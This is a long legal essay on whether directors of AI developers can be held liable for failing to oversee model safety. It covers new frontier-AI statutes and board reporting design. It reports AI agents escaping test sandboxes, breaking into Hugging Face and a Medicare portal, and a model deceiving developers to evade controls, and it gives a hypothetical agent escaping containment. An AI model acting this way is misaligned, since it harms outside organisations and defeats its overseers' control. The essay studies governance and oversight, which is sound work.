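In these suits, authors or artists first accuse a company of training AI on their work without permission, and a stockholder then accuses the directors of letting it happen. Adobe's leaders faced such a suit in April, according to The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026). A stockholder sued Microsoft's leaders on 30 June, and Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes a similar suit against Apple's leaders in August.

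The newest suit is *Rosen v. Pichai*, filed on 11 November against thirteen of Alphabet's directors and officers. Phil Rosen, a stockholder, accuses them of "adopting and implementing an unlawful business strategy" that relied on copyrighted works and people's recorded voices (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*). He also says Alphabet overpaid when it spent almost $170 billion on its own shares, because investors did not know about the legal risk. He wants damages for the company and changes to how its board oversees compliance with copyright and biometric privacy law. Alphabet had not responded by 29 November.

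Rosen's main accusation resembles a Massey claim, since he says the leaders chose to break the law. He also says the board ignored red flags, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. For either claim, he needs facts showing that the directors knew the training was illegal, and an infringement suit by an author is only an accusation.

The Microsoft complaint has a different weakness. It alleges that the board "received regular reports and approved the key decisions" on AI strategy, as quoted in The D&O Diary's *New Microsoft Derivative Lawsuit, Silent AI, and D&O Exposure* (2026). This allegation helps show what the directors knew, but it also concedes that information was reaching them, which would undermine an information-systems claim.

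These suits may never produce a Delaware ruling. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington and Apple in California, so Delaware law does not govern their directors' duties. Delaware law governs the duties of Alphabet's directors, but Rosen sued in a federal court in California, and the Court of Chancery would not have to follow that court's reading of Delaware law.

Insurance may affect how such cases end. The D&O Diary reports that several insurers have written exclusions for AI claims, though competition for customers makes them hard to impose. If the exclusions spread, more directors could go to trial with little cover, as Blue Bell's did in 2026.

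### Two AI companies and one conglomerate

OpenAI Group PBC, Anthropic PBC and Alphabet are all Delaware corporations, so *Marchand* applies to their directors. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter.

Being a public benefit corporation does not give injured outsiders a right to sue. Under Delaware's corporation statute, only stockholders with a minimum holding, generally 2 per cent, can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance stockholders' interests with the public benefit and the interests of others affected by the company. A director who has no conflict of interest but balances these badly has not acted in bad faith, unless the charter provides otherwise. But the corporate form may help a plaintiff show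 that safety is central to the company. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they exist to make advanced AI benefit humanity, so their directors would find it awkward to argue that the safety of that AI is a minor concern.

OpenAI and Anthropic look much like Blue Bell on most of the other facts that mattered to Strine. Each company depends on a family of closely related models, and customers who stopped trusting those models would have little reason to stay. Huge numbers of people use the models, which fits Zurn's description of products "widely distributed and used by consumers". The directors also could not easily claim that they had never thought of the danger. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over attacks by OpenAI's AI agents, alleges that the company has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for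 nearly a decade.

The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics divides the mission-critical risks in the cases into groups. One includes legal duties central to a company with a single business, where a breach could stop it from doing business. Another includes risks in areas the company depends on heavily, where non-binding standards exist but no binding law applies. Until recently model safety belonged mostly in the second group, but new statutes have moved part of it into the first.

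The Center also suggests that a court might treat an AI risk as mission critical only in an "extreme hypothetical." That seems to misread the SolarWinds ruling. Glasscock used that phrase when discussing whether directors could be liable for a business risk when no law had been broken, and he readily agreed that cybersecurity was mission critical for SolarWinds.

It is harder to say whether model safety is mission critical at Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising but also uses its models in its search engine and sells them through its cloud business. A judge could treat model safety as one concern among dozens if she saw Alphabet as an advertising company, but would put it close to the core of the business if she saw Alphabet as a company that answers people's questions. Neither description is wrong, and the AmerisourceBergen rulings do not help a judge choose between them,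 because everything that company did was part of the drug trade.

A rule limited to monoline companies would leave out much of the industry. In November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued the "Frontier AI Companies" over the safety of their models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and companies in the SpaceX group as defendants. Google, Meta and the SpaceX group also sell advertising or launch rockets. Other income doesn't make a company's model less dangerous, and Zurn called aircraft safety mission critical without requiring Boeing to be a monoline company.

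A stockholder would probably need different proof at Anthropic than at Alphabet. At Anthropic, a judge could infer from the nature of the business that every director knew model safety needed watching. A stockholder of Alphabet would be wise to find minutes, a ranking of the company's risks or a warning sent to the board. Marriott's directors had ranked cybersecurity as their company's biggest risk, and a similar ranking of model safety at Alphabet would make it hard to argue that the risk was peripheral.

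### What the new statutes require

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), which came first, requires a large frontier developer to write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages the most serious risks. The developer must also send the state government summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, so Google's advertising revenue counts toward the threshold.

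The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can be penalized for missing documents, unreported incidents and certain false statements, or if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

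New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought it close to SB 53. The largest developers will have to report safety incidents and "implement, publish, and adhere to" safety frameworks (Davis Polk, *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

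The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before that date. All providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also evaluate the models, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

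A Delaware judge might treat a breach of the European Act as a breach of positive law too. Vice Chancellor Will discounted the British regulator's fine against Marriott because nobody had shown that the directors knowingly allowed a violation. Her reasoning would not rule out a claim by a plaintiff who could show that.

### From a safety question to a compliance question

Suppose a developer states in its framework that it will test every new model for its ability to help a beginner make a biological weapon, and will not release a model that fails until certain safeguards are in place. A launch is running late, so managers skip the test. The directors learn of this and say nothing.

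Before 2026, the directors could have defended their silence as a judgement about speed and caution. Even if that judgement was terrible, the business judgment rule would probably have protected it as long as no law was broken. Under SB 53, skipping the test breaches the developer's framework and therefore the statute. A court would have to decide only whether the developer followed its framework and, if it did not, whether the directors knew, without having to decide how much testing is sensible.

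The court's reasoning in *Clovis* was similar, since RECIST bound the company only through its protocol with the FDA. SB 53 makes a developer's own safety promises binding in a similar way, which the payment card standard in the Marriott case never was.

The statute also makes an information-systems claim easier to frame. A plaintiff could ask how the directors would have learned that managers had departed from the framework. If managers told the board about safety only when they thought it worth mentioning, the board would be relying on the kind of discretion that Strine criticised at Blue Bell.

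One weakness is that the developer writes the rules it must obey. The law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, and a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. KQED reports that, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. If a board properly approves a weaker framework, the company can comply fully with it while taking more risk.

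New York's rules may become more specific. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that the amended Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. The legislature said in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". "Due care" is a term from negligence law, though, and a developer's lack of care would not by itself make its directors disloyal.

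### Harms outside the statutes

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), mainly addresses catastrophic risks. It defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or certain serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

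The Blue Bell outbreak, which killed three people, fell far below this threshold. The table applies SB 53 to five possible harms from AI.

| Harm | Must the framework address the risk? | Must the developer report the event? |
|---|---|---|
| A user kills himself after long conversations with a chatbot | No | Probably not |
| Thieves copy a model that the company has not released | Yes | Only if someone dies or is injured as a result |
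| AI agents break into another company during a safety test | Only if such an attack could be catastrophic | Probably not, if nobody is hurt |
| Criminals use a model to make a weapon that kills 100 people | Yes | Yes |
| The developer's share price collapses | No | No |

The third row describes the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. KQED explains that the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because it injured nobody and began in an excluded type of safety evaluation. The California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators deliberately limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. One category still requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

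The last row matters because a derivative suit is about the company's losses. SB 53 does not count lost share value as damage to property, so stockholders cannot use their own losses to show that an incident was a catastrophe under the statute.

General laws fill some of the gaps. The California Attorney General sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, and the nonprofit groups also relied on unfair competition law. These are positive law too, but they are broad, which matters because a plaintiff has to show knowledge. A director can more easily know that the company skipped a test promised in its framework than predict that a court will consider a poorly secured test environment a nuisance. A government lawsuit makes knowledge easier to show, because directors who have read the complaint can no longer claim they weren't warned.

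### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

Those nineteen days are good evidence for one part of the mission-critical argument. Strine reasoned that Blue Bell could not thrive unless people trusted its ice cream, and Slights reasoned that Clovis had nothing to sell without the FDA's approval. After June 2026, it was much harder for a director of an AI company to defend the belief that regulators could fine the company but would not stop its main product.

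The withdrawal still differed from Blue Bell's recall in two ways. Blue Bell recalled unsafe ice cream, whereas export controls restrict who may obtain a technology, so their use does not establish that a product is defective or has injured anyone. Blue Bell also had to take back every tub and close its plants, while a developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off and on again. It could not do this with a model whose files it had let the public download.

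The most important difference for an oversight claim is that a government can order a withdrawal even if the company has broken no law. A stockholder who sued over lost sales in June would have to identify a duty that Anthropic's directors neglected and show that better reporting would have prevented the order. Testing the ice cream could have revealed the listeria, but it is less clear how a safety report to the board could have affected the Commerce Department's decision. The episode shows that Anthropic depends heavily on its best models and on the government's tolerance of them, but it is weak evidence that anyone oversaw them badly.

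If Lawfare is right that the government now runs a licensing system in practice, frontier developers look more like Clovis, whose only valuable asset was a drug awaiting approval. But a court could compare Clovis's conduct with a written protocol. An informal licence without published conditions gives a plaintiff much less to compare a developer's conduct with.

### Reasons a court might hesitate

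Food inspectors had detailed rules to apply, such as Oklahoma's limit on coliforms, and could identify a hazard like a dripping pipe without a general theory of food safety. Mondaq reports that the plaintiff in the Teligent case could likewise point to FDA compliance as a central risk. Statutes on frontier AI are new and mostly regulate procedure and disclosure, so a judge could reasonably say that they do not yet amount to a safety code.

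That objection is strongest when a plaintiff claims that a model was too dangerous to release. It is much weaker when the plaintiff claims that the directors had no way to learn whether the company was following its framework, since a recent statute is as binding as an older one.

Measurement is a more serious difficulty, because tests of AI models are harder to interpret than tests for *Listeria monocytogenes*. A laboratory can identify the bacterium in a sample, and another can check the result. KQED reports that before the July attack, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to see how good the models were at hacking. A director who saw an alarming result from such a test might honestly accept the managers' explanation that customers would get a safer version.

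This would matter greatly in a red-flags claim. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) reads Zurn's August ruling as requiring warnings that "clearly signal illegality or impending corporate damage" and closely relate to the harm that followed. An ambiguous test score is not such a warning. But technical difficulty does not always protect directors. Slights rejected that excuse from Clovis's board of experts. The nearest equivalent of Clovis's labelled slides would be a slide showing that a model had crossed a danger threshold in the company's own framework.

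Another objection is that much of the harm from AI would fall on outsiders, whereas an oversight claim compensates the company. Blue Bell lost its sales and its plants' output because of the outbreak. If a model helped someone make a weapon, the weapon might kill people who had never used the model, and the developer would lose money only if courts made it pay, regulators stopped it or customers left. Fines of $1 million per violation would barely affect a company with billions in revenue.

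This argument bears more on damages than on whether the risk is mission critical. The passengers who died on Boeing's aircraft were the airlines' customers, not Boeing's, and Zurn still treated their safety as central to the company. But a stockholder must eventually prove a loss to the company, so a disaster that cost the developer little would make a weak case even if it killed many people.

Courts may also see choices about AI safety as ordinary business decisions. Every developer has to choose how long to test a model, how much to spend on safeguards and whether to release before a rival. Nelles and colleagues report that Zurn emphasised the deference Delaware directors receive. Law professor Pierluigi Matera argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that AI changes how directors show good faith but does not lower the standard for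 liability.

Both points are right, but they do not defeat a properly framed information-systems claim. A judge can require a board to find out about the risks of a release without judging whether the company should have released the model. Matera himself thinks AI can be mission critical at companies that use it for essential compliance work, such as banks that rely on it to detect money laundering. If so, it would be strange to exclude the companies that make the AI.

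### Users, security and catastrophic misuse

Harm to users is the closest match to the Blue Bell facts, because in both cases the company's main product harms an ordinary consumer. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him. SB 53 was not written for such cases, but since January 2026 another California law, SB 243, has required operators of "companion chatbots" to maintain a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide. Whether SB 243 covers a general-purpose assistant depends on whether the assistant can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship.

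A stockholder who could prove that directors had ignored reports of such harm might not need the mission-critical label. In 2026 Chancellor McCormick let claims proceed against some directors and officers of eXp World Holdings, an estate agency, over their response to red flags of sexual misconduct, according to Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026). An isolated tragedy among hundreds of millions of users would be weaker evidence than a pattern of complaints. Without proof that the reports reached the board, the stockholder would have to rely on an information-systems claim, where the similarity to Blue Bell would help.

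If outsiders steal a model, the developer is a victim, as Marriott and SolarWinds were. But SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover the protection of unreleased models, and the European Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. A plaintiff could now cite these requirements to answer the objection that defeated SolarWinds' stockholders, who could cite no comparable duty.

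If the developer's own agents attack someone else, the company is no longer the victim. The agents are its product, or a test version of it, and the company has at least some control over their behaviour, as Blue Bell had over contamination. It may still be unclear which law the company has broken. KQED quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute as saying that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that law punishes intentional intrusions, and OpenAI had not told its models to leave the test environment. The attorney general's civil suit avoids this problem because unfair competition and nuisance claims do not require proof that the company intended a break-in.

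Catastrophic misuse has the clearest statutory basis. SB 53 and the European Act both require the largest developers to assess the risk of it, and RAISE will require them to follow a framework for managing that risk. A board with no way of hearing about those assessments would look a lot like the board Strine described. But a criminal would directly cause the harm, so the plaintiff would have to show that better oversight would have stopped him. That would be hard if he could have got the same help from other models or public sources.

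Directors are supposed to watch for catastrophe before it happens, but a stockholder can sue for damages only after the company has lost something. If managers skipped a required assessment and nothing went wrong, the company's only loss might be a $1 million fine, too little to pay for years of litigation.

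## What safety reporting to an AI company's board would have to look like

A stockholder who sued an AI developer's directors after a disaster would start where Marchand started, by asking what the board had arranged to hear. The six practices missing at Blue Bell can be turned into six questions about model safety:

- Does a board committee have model safety in its charter?
- Must managers report test results, risks and incidents to the board, or do they choose what to mention?
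- Does the board take up the subject on fixed dates?
- When staff see a warning, does it reach the directors?
- Do the directors hear about failed tests as well as passed ones?
- Would the minutes show that they discussed safety regularly?

For OpenAI and Anthropic, public documents are enough to answer the first question fairly well and the second and third in part. Answering the last three requires minutes and board papers, which outsiders rarely see.

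### The committees at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee in 2024. Its original members included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024), so he would have been helping to review his own decisions. Later that year the company made the committee an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee can delay a release until they have dealt with its concerns.

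The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to the change. One lets the committee halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Another requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by two advocacy groups on OpenAI's compliance with these conditions, cites evidence that the committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, that the committee had formally asked for two delays and had caused others by requesting more information.

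That is far more than Blue Bell's board had. But the OpenAI Foundation describes the committee as part of the Foundation's board, and a stockholder in the company would sue the company's directors. Those directors would have to show that the committee's work kept them informed too. Most of the Foundation's directors sit on both boards, which helps them show this. Kolter does not, though he may observe the company's board meetings. The conditions also call for an audit and risk committee on the company's board, but Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committee exists.

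The published promise of briefings covers major releases, but a model can do harm long before its release, while the company is still training or testing it. The Foundation's board set out the committee's authority in a written consent that OpenAI has not published, so outsiders cannot tell whether managers must report incidents at those stages. There is also no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time directors, has its own staff to look for them.

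Anthropic divides power differently. Under its share prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the directors. Its trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The board's safety and risk committee helps to oversee the safety and security of models, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026).

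Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing severe risks, relies on Risk Reports and covers their timing, contents and outside review. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a report's assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans can go ahead. According to Sharma, the board and the trust must both approve the report when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to risks that other developers are creating anyway. Anthropic says the trust has also been able to ask for an external review of a report since April 2026.

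A report that directors must approve is a better channel than a briefing, because managers cannot lawfully treat the board's silence as agreement. But managers would not need that approval if they argued that a model is safe in itself, and not merely no worse than its rivals. They might therefore consult the board least often when they are most confident, and confidence was part of the problem at Blue Bell. Sharma asks who makes sure that managers obtain the approvals before they proceed. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate for the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

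None of this shows whether bad news reaches the directors of either company. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little. The public learned of OpenAI's two formal delays because a director had to testify in a lawsuit about something else. It still does not know which models were involved or why the committee wanted the delays.

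### When did OpenAI's directors hear about the agents?

On 18 June 2026, one of OpenAI's internal agents broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal. It had been researching medical spending and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September.

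That 84-day delay has two parts. For up to 55 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, a problem Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, describes as the latest of several such cases. Better monitoring might have shortened this part, but a rule about telling the board could not have, because nobody had anything to tell. The other 29 days or more came after the security team had recorded the incident. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to finish investigating before it gave the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

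The Australian government was also slow. Services Australia opened the email about a day and a half after it arrived, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

No public source gives the date when OpenAI's board, or its Safety and Security Committee, learned of the Medicare breach. Altman is a director, so the board's knowledge depends partly on his. Bot Mutiny, relaying a report in the *Guardian*, writes that Australia's acting prime minister met him in September and later said that Altman had not mentioned the breach. He may have known and not raised it, or he may not have known, which would mean the news had not reached the chief executive weeks after his security team recorded it. In either case, the other directors may or may not have heard about it.

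OpenAI staff had warnings before the July attack on Hugging Face. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, set out the dates in a letter to Altman. Agents first got past the company's internet boundary on 26 May. Its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and both times the evaluations continued. Not For Private Gain reports that the staff who responded on 27 June advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". When agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. About 700 agents later attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI took about a week to realise its own models were responsible.

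Staff seem to have treated each warning as a local fault to repair, much as Blue Bell's managers in Oklahoma cleaned a spot and carried on. Each repair may have been sensible, but someone who saw all the warnings together would have had more reason to stop the tests. A report to the board can bring such warnings together.

According to Not For Private Gain, it is not publicly known whether the committee had been told about the earlier failures. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack, so its directors evidently learned of the attack afterwards. The dates would matter greatly in a lawsuit. If directors knew of the warning on 27 June and knowingly let dangerous tests continue, a stockholder would have the beginnings of a red-flags claim. If they didn't know because nobody was required to tell them, she would try an information-systems claim instead. If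 they had a working system, first heard in late July and then demanded changes, neither claim would be likely to succeed.

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious.

### One failed test at an invented company

Tern is an invented Delaware company with one product, an AI agent that does office work. In one year, its staff run 48 safety evaluations, of which the agent passes 41 and fails seven. In three incidents, the agent does something unauthorised at a customer's business, and in twelve near misses, a safeguard or luck prevents harm. Tern is large enough that California law requires it to follow its own safety framework, which forbids releasing a model that escapes from its test environment in more than 1 per cent of trials.

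On 3 March an engineer runs 200 trials of a new version, and it escapes in nine of them, or 4.5 per cent. Her colleagues add a filter and run 20 more trials, with no escapes. Tern releases the new version in April. In October it crosses from one customer's system into another's and deletes records, and Tern pays $90 million in compensation.

The second test provided almost no evidence that the filter worked. If the filter had no effect and the agent still escaped 4.5 per cent of the time, the chance of twenty clean trials was 0.955²⁰, or about 40 per cent. Tern would have needed about 300 clean trials to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 per cent. Even a director who didn't know the formula could ask why the second test was a tenth of the size of the first.

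How Tern reports to its board determines whether any director could ask. The table shows what the directors would hear about the same year under three reporting designs.

| | No board channel | A committee that hears only good news | A fixed schedule with thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 evaluations | Nothing | The 41 passes | All the results, every quarter |
| Three incidents | One, from a newspaper | One, which managers describe as resolved | All three, each within two days |
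| Twelve near misses | Nothing | Nothing | All twelve, every quarter |
| The test of 3 March | Nothing | "All released models passed" | Nine escapes in 200 trials, by 5 March |

If Tern has no channel for reporting safety results to the board, the engineer's result goes to the head of safety, who discusses it with the chief executive, who then approves the release. The April minutes read, "Management reported that the new model launched on schedule." The stockholder would have a strong information-systems claim, because Tern has one product with an obvious danger and its minutes cover launches but never tests. Having a testing team would not protect the directors, because the team reports only to managers. A judge would probably let the suit go ahead, though the stockholder would find bad faith harder to prove at trial. She would have no red-flags claim against directors who had seen no warning.

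Suppose Tern has a safety committee that meets every quarter and lets the chief executive decide what to present. The head of safety drafts a slide listing the nine escapes. The chief executive replaces it with one that reads "All released models passed their safety tests", which is true if the repeat counts. The minutes record that the committee "received a favourable report on safety".

An information-systems claim against these directors would probably be weak. The stockholder would cite Strine's objection to boards that let managers choose what to tell them. The directors would cite SolarWinds, where Glasscock accepted a reporting system in which one committee had held a single briefing in 26 months, and point out that Tern's committee met four times in a year. The stockholder's position would improve if the committee's charter did not mention model safety, or if the committee had never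 asked to see a failed test. A red-flags claim would be even weaker. A suspicious director might have wondered about the word "released", but missing such a hint is carelessness, which is not enough for liability.

The chief executive would be in much more trouble than the directors. He knew that the model had exceeded a limit, kept the figure from the committee and released the model based on twenty trials. Exculpation would also not protect him as an officer in such a suit, so a stockholder might do better to focus on him.

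Under the third design, the board requires the head of safety to send the committee every result each quarter, and to send any result that exceeds a framework limit to the committee's chair within two days, without asking the chief executive. Tern cannot release the model until the committee has recorded a decision. The chair has the figures by 5 March. The minutes of 9 March read: "Containment test: nine escapes in 200 trials; limit, two. The committee ordered at least 300 further trials and an outside review before any release."

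If the agent passes the longer test, Tern releases it in June, and the October accident still happens, a claim that the board had no reporting system would be hopeless. A claim that the directors ignored red flags would be weak, because they saw a warning and acted on it. The stockholders in the second Boeing suit could not disprove that Boeing's directors had done the same.

But the committee could also have read about the nine escapes and approved the April release without asking anything further. That would give the stockholder her best claim under any of the designs, because the directors would have known that the company was over a limit the law required it to respect, and their own minutes would prove it. Her claim would resemble the one against Clovis's board, though the number involved would be simpler.

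The thresholds are the hardest part of such a rule to write. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a starting point. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, companies that sign it must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. Those reports go to regulators, and there is no good reason for directors to learn of an incident later than regulators do.

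Thresholds based on harm would still miss some useful warnings. OpenAI's agents once filled a dormant wiki with posts, an incident that didn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. Blue Bell's positive swabs were also warnings that a harm threshold would have missed. Tern's board could require that the third near miss of the same kind in a quarter go straight to the committee's chair. A run of minor events would then reach the directors even if no single one seemed worth their time.

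### What a stockholder could obtain after 2025

Tern's stockholder would need documents before bringing any of these claims. Judges used to have more freedom to decide which records beyond the formal board papers a stockholder could inspect, and they sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails. In March 2025 Delaware's legislature amended section 220 to define which books and records a stockholder may inspect.

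The three items on the statutory list that matter most for an oversight claim are the minutes of the board and its committees, records of any action they took, and materials they received "in connection with actions taken". The stockholder must describe her purpose and the documents she wants with reasonable particularity, and the documents must relate specifically to that purpose. To get anything else, she must generally show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than she would face at trial, that the particular record is necessary and essential.

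The change would do little to weaken her case if Tern had no channel for reporting safety to its board. Her best evidence would be board minutes that never mention safety, and she could still get those. Keeping no minutes would not protect a board, because a judge can then order the company to produce their functional equivalent.

The amended law would give the most protection to the committee that heard only good news, even though its directors would learn the least. Its minutes would show four meetings and four favourable reports, so the directors would appear informed. To prove that managers had withheld something, the stockholder would need the engineer's result or the slide that the chief executive replaced, and neither went to a director. To obtain either, she would have to prove that she needed that specific document, which she might not know existed.

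A fixed reporting schedule and thresholds would put the important facts in the minutes. But a company could still argue that the words "in connection with actions taken" exclude slides from a briefing at which the directors made no decision. If judges accepted that argument, stockholders could lose access to the slides they need most, because red-flags claims are usually about directors who did nothing. Much of the Clovis case rested on presentations that directors had watched without acting.

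A company may also require the stockholder to agree that any complaint she files will be treated as including everything the company gave her. A judge deciding whether to dismiss the suit could then read the favourable minutes along with the ones she quoted.

Marchand could show what Blue Bell's managers knew partly because government inspectors had written it down. AI developers have no equivalent of the FDA's plant inspections, so a stockholder would depend on leaks, lawsuits and whatever the company disclosed. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine what had happened. Casar complained that they had only six days of supervised access and could look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July. That period excluded the May message board where the agents had first communicated. He also wrote that OpenAI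 had not released the logs he asked for or said how many times its models had reached the internet without permission.

OpenAI's structure might also prevent a stockholder in its business from getting the minutes of the Safety and Security Committee, the committee most likely to have discussed the agents. Section 220 gives stockholders access to the records of their own company and, in some cases, its subsidiaries, but this committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. The stockholder could still ask for whatever the company's own board received, and if the board received nothing, that would help her case.

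Anthropic's stockholders don't have that difficulty with its safety and risk committee, which is part of the company's own board. Since the company went public on 19 November 2026, anyone can buy a share and make a demand. Sharma notes that outside investors need at least 10 per cent of certain voting shares, held for a year, to enforce the agreement behind the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That threshold does not apply to every stockholder remedy. An ordinary oversight claim, like the one Marchand brought with twenty-nine shares, concerns the directors' duties to the company, not the terms of the trust.

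In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, decided in February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the provisions of the 2025 legislation that shield some deals between a company and its directors or controlling stockholders, including their application to events before the act passed. The court did not rule on the act's changes to section 220, so the limits on inspection remain in force.

### Paper and safety

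Someone who builds AI systems might object that engineers would spend their time on reports and directors would initial them, but the model would be no less dangerous. The events of 2026 give that objection some support. OpenAI had a committee with the power to halt releases and a Preparedness Framework for deciding when a model was safe enough to release, but its agents still attacked Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the evaluations involved.

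The framework had also fallen behind the company's models. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year but had not updated it since April 2025. The framework left the safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities to a later version, but OpenAI gave its Astra model that label for cyber operations before writing that version. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would update the framework and slow its training in the meantime.

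Legal duties can lead a company to write weaker safety documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's law and the European code. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of OpenAI's earlier Preparedness Framework, which provides for stopping development when a model reaches critical capabilities in certain fields. The newer document has no such provision. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, but a board that checked compliance only with that one would not learn whether the company was keeping its stricter commitments.

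The best evidence on the other side is Kolter's testimony. He said his committee met no pushback when it asked for delays, so its requests did delay releases. It is unknown whether the delays made the models safer, since nobody has published what OpenAI did with the extra time.

As a harder test of whether a safeguard is real, Sharma suggests that before a launch, the board ask the chief financial officer what a 90-day delay would do to the company's cash, its customers and its managers' pay. If Tern would run out of money in the second month, its committee could stop a release only in theory. Sharma also wants anyone who overrides a pause to record the reasons before the release, and clear consequences for managers who bypass the rules. The added paperwork would make it harder to go ahead with a release quietly.

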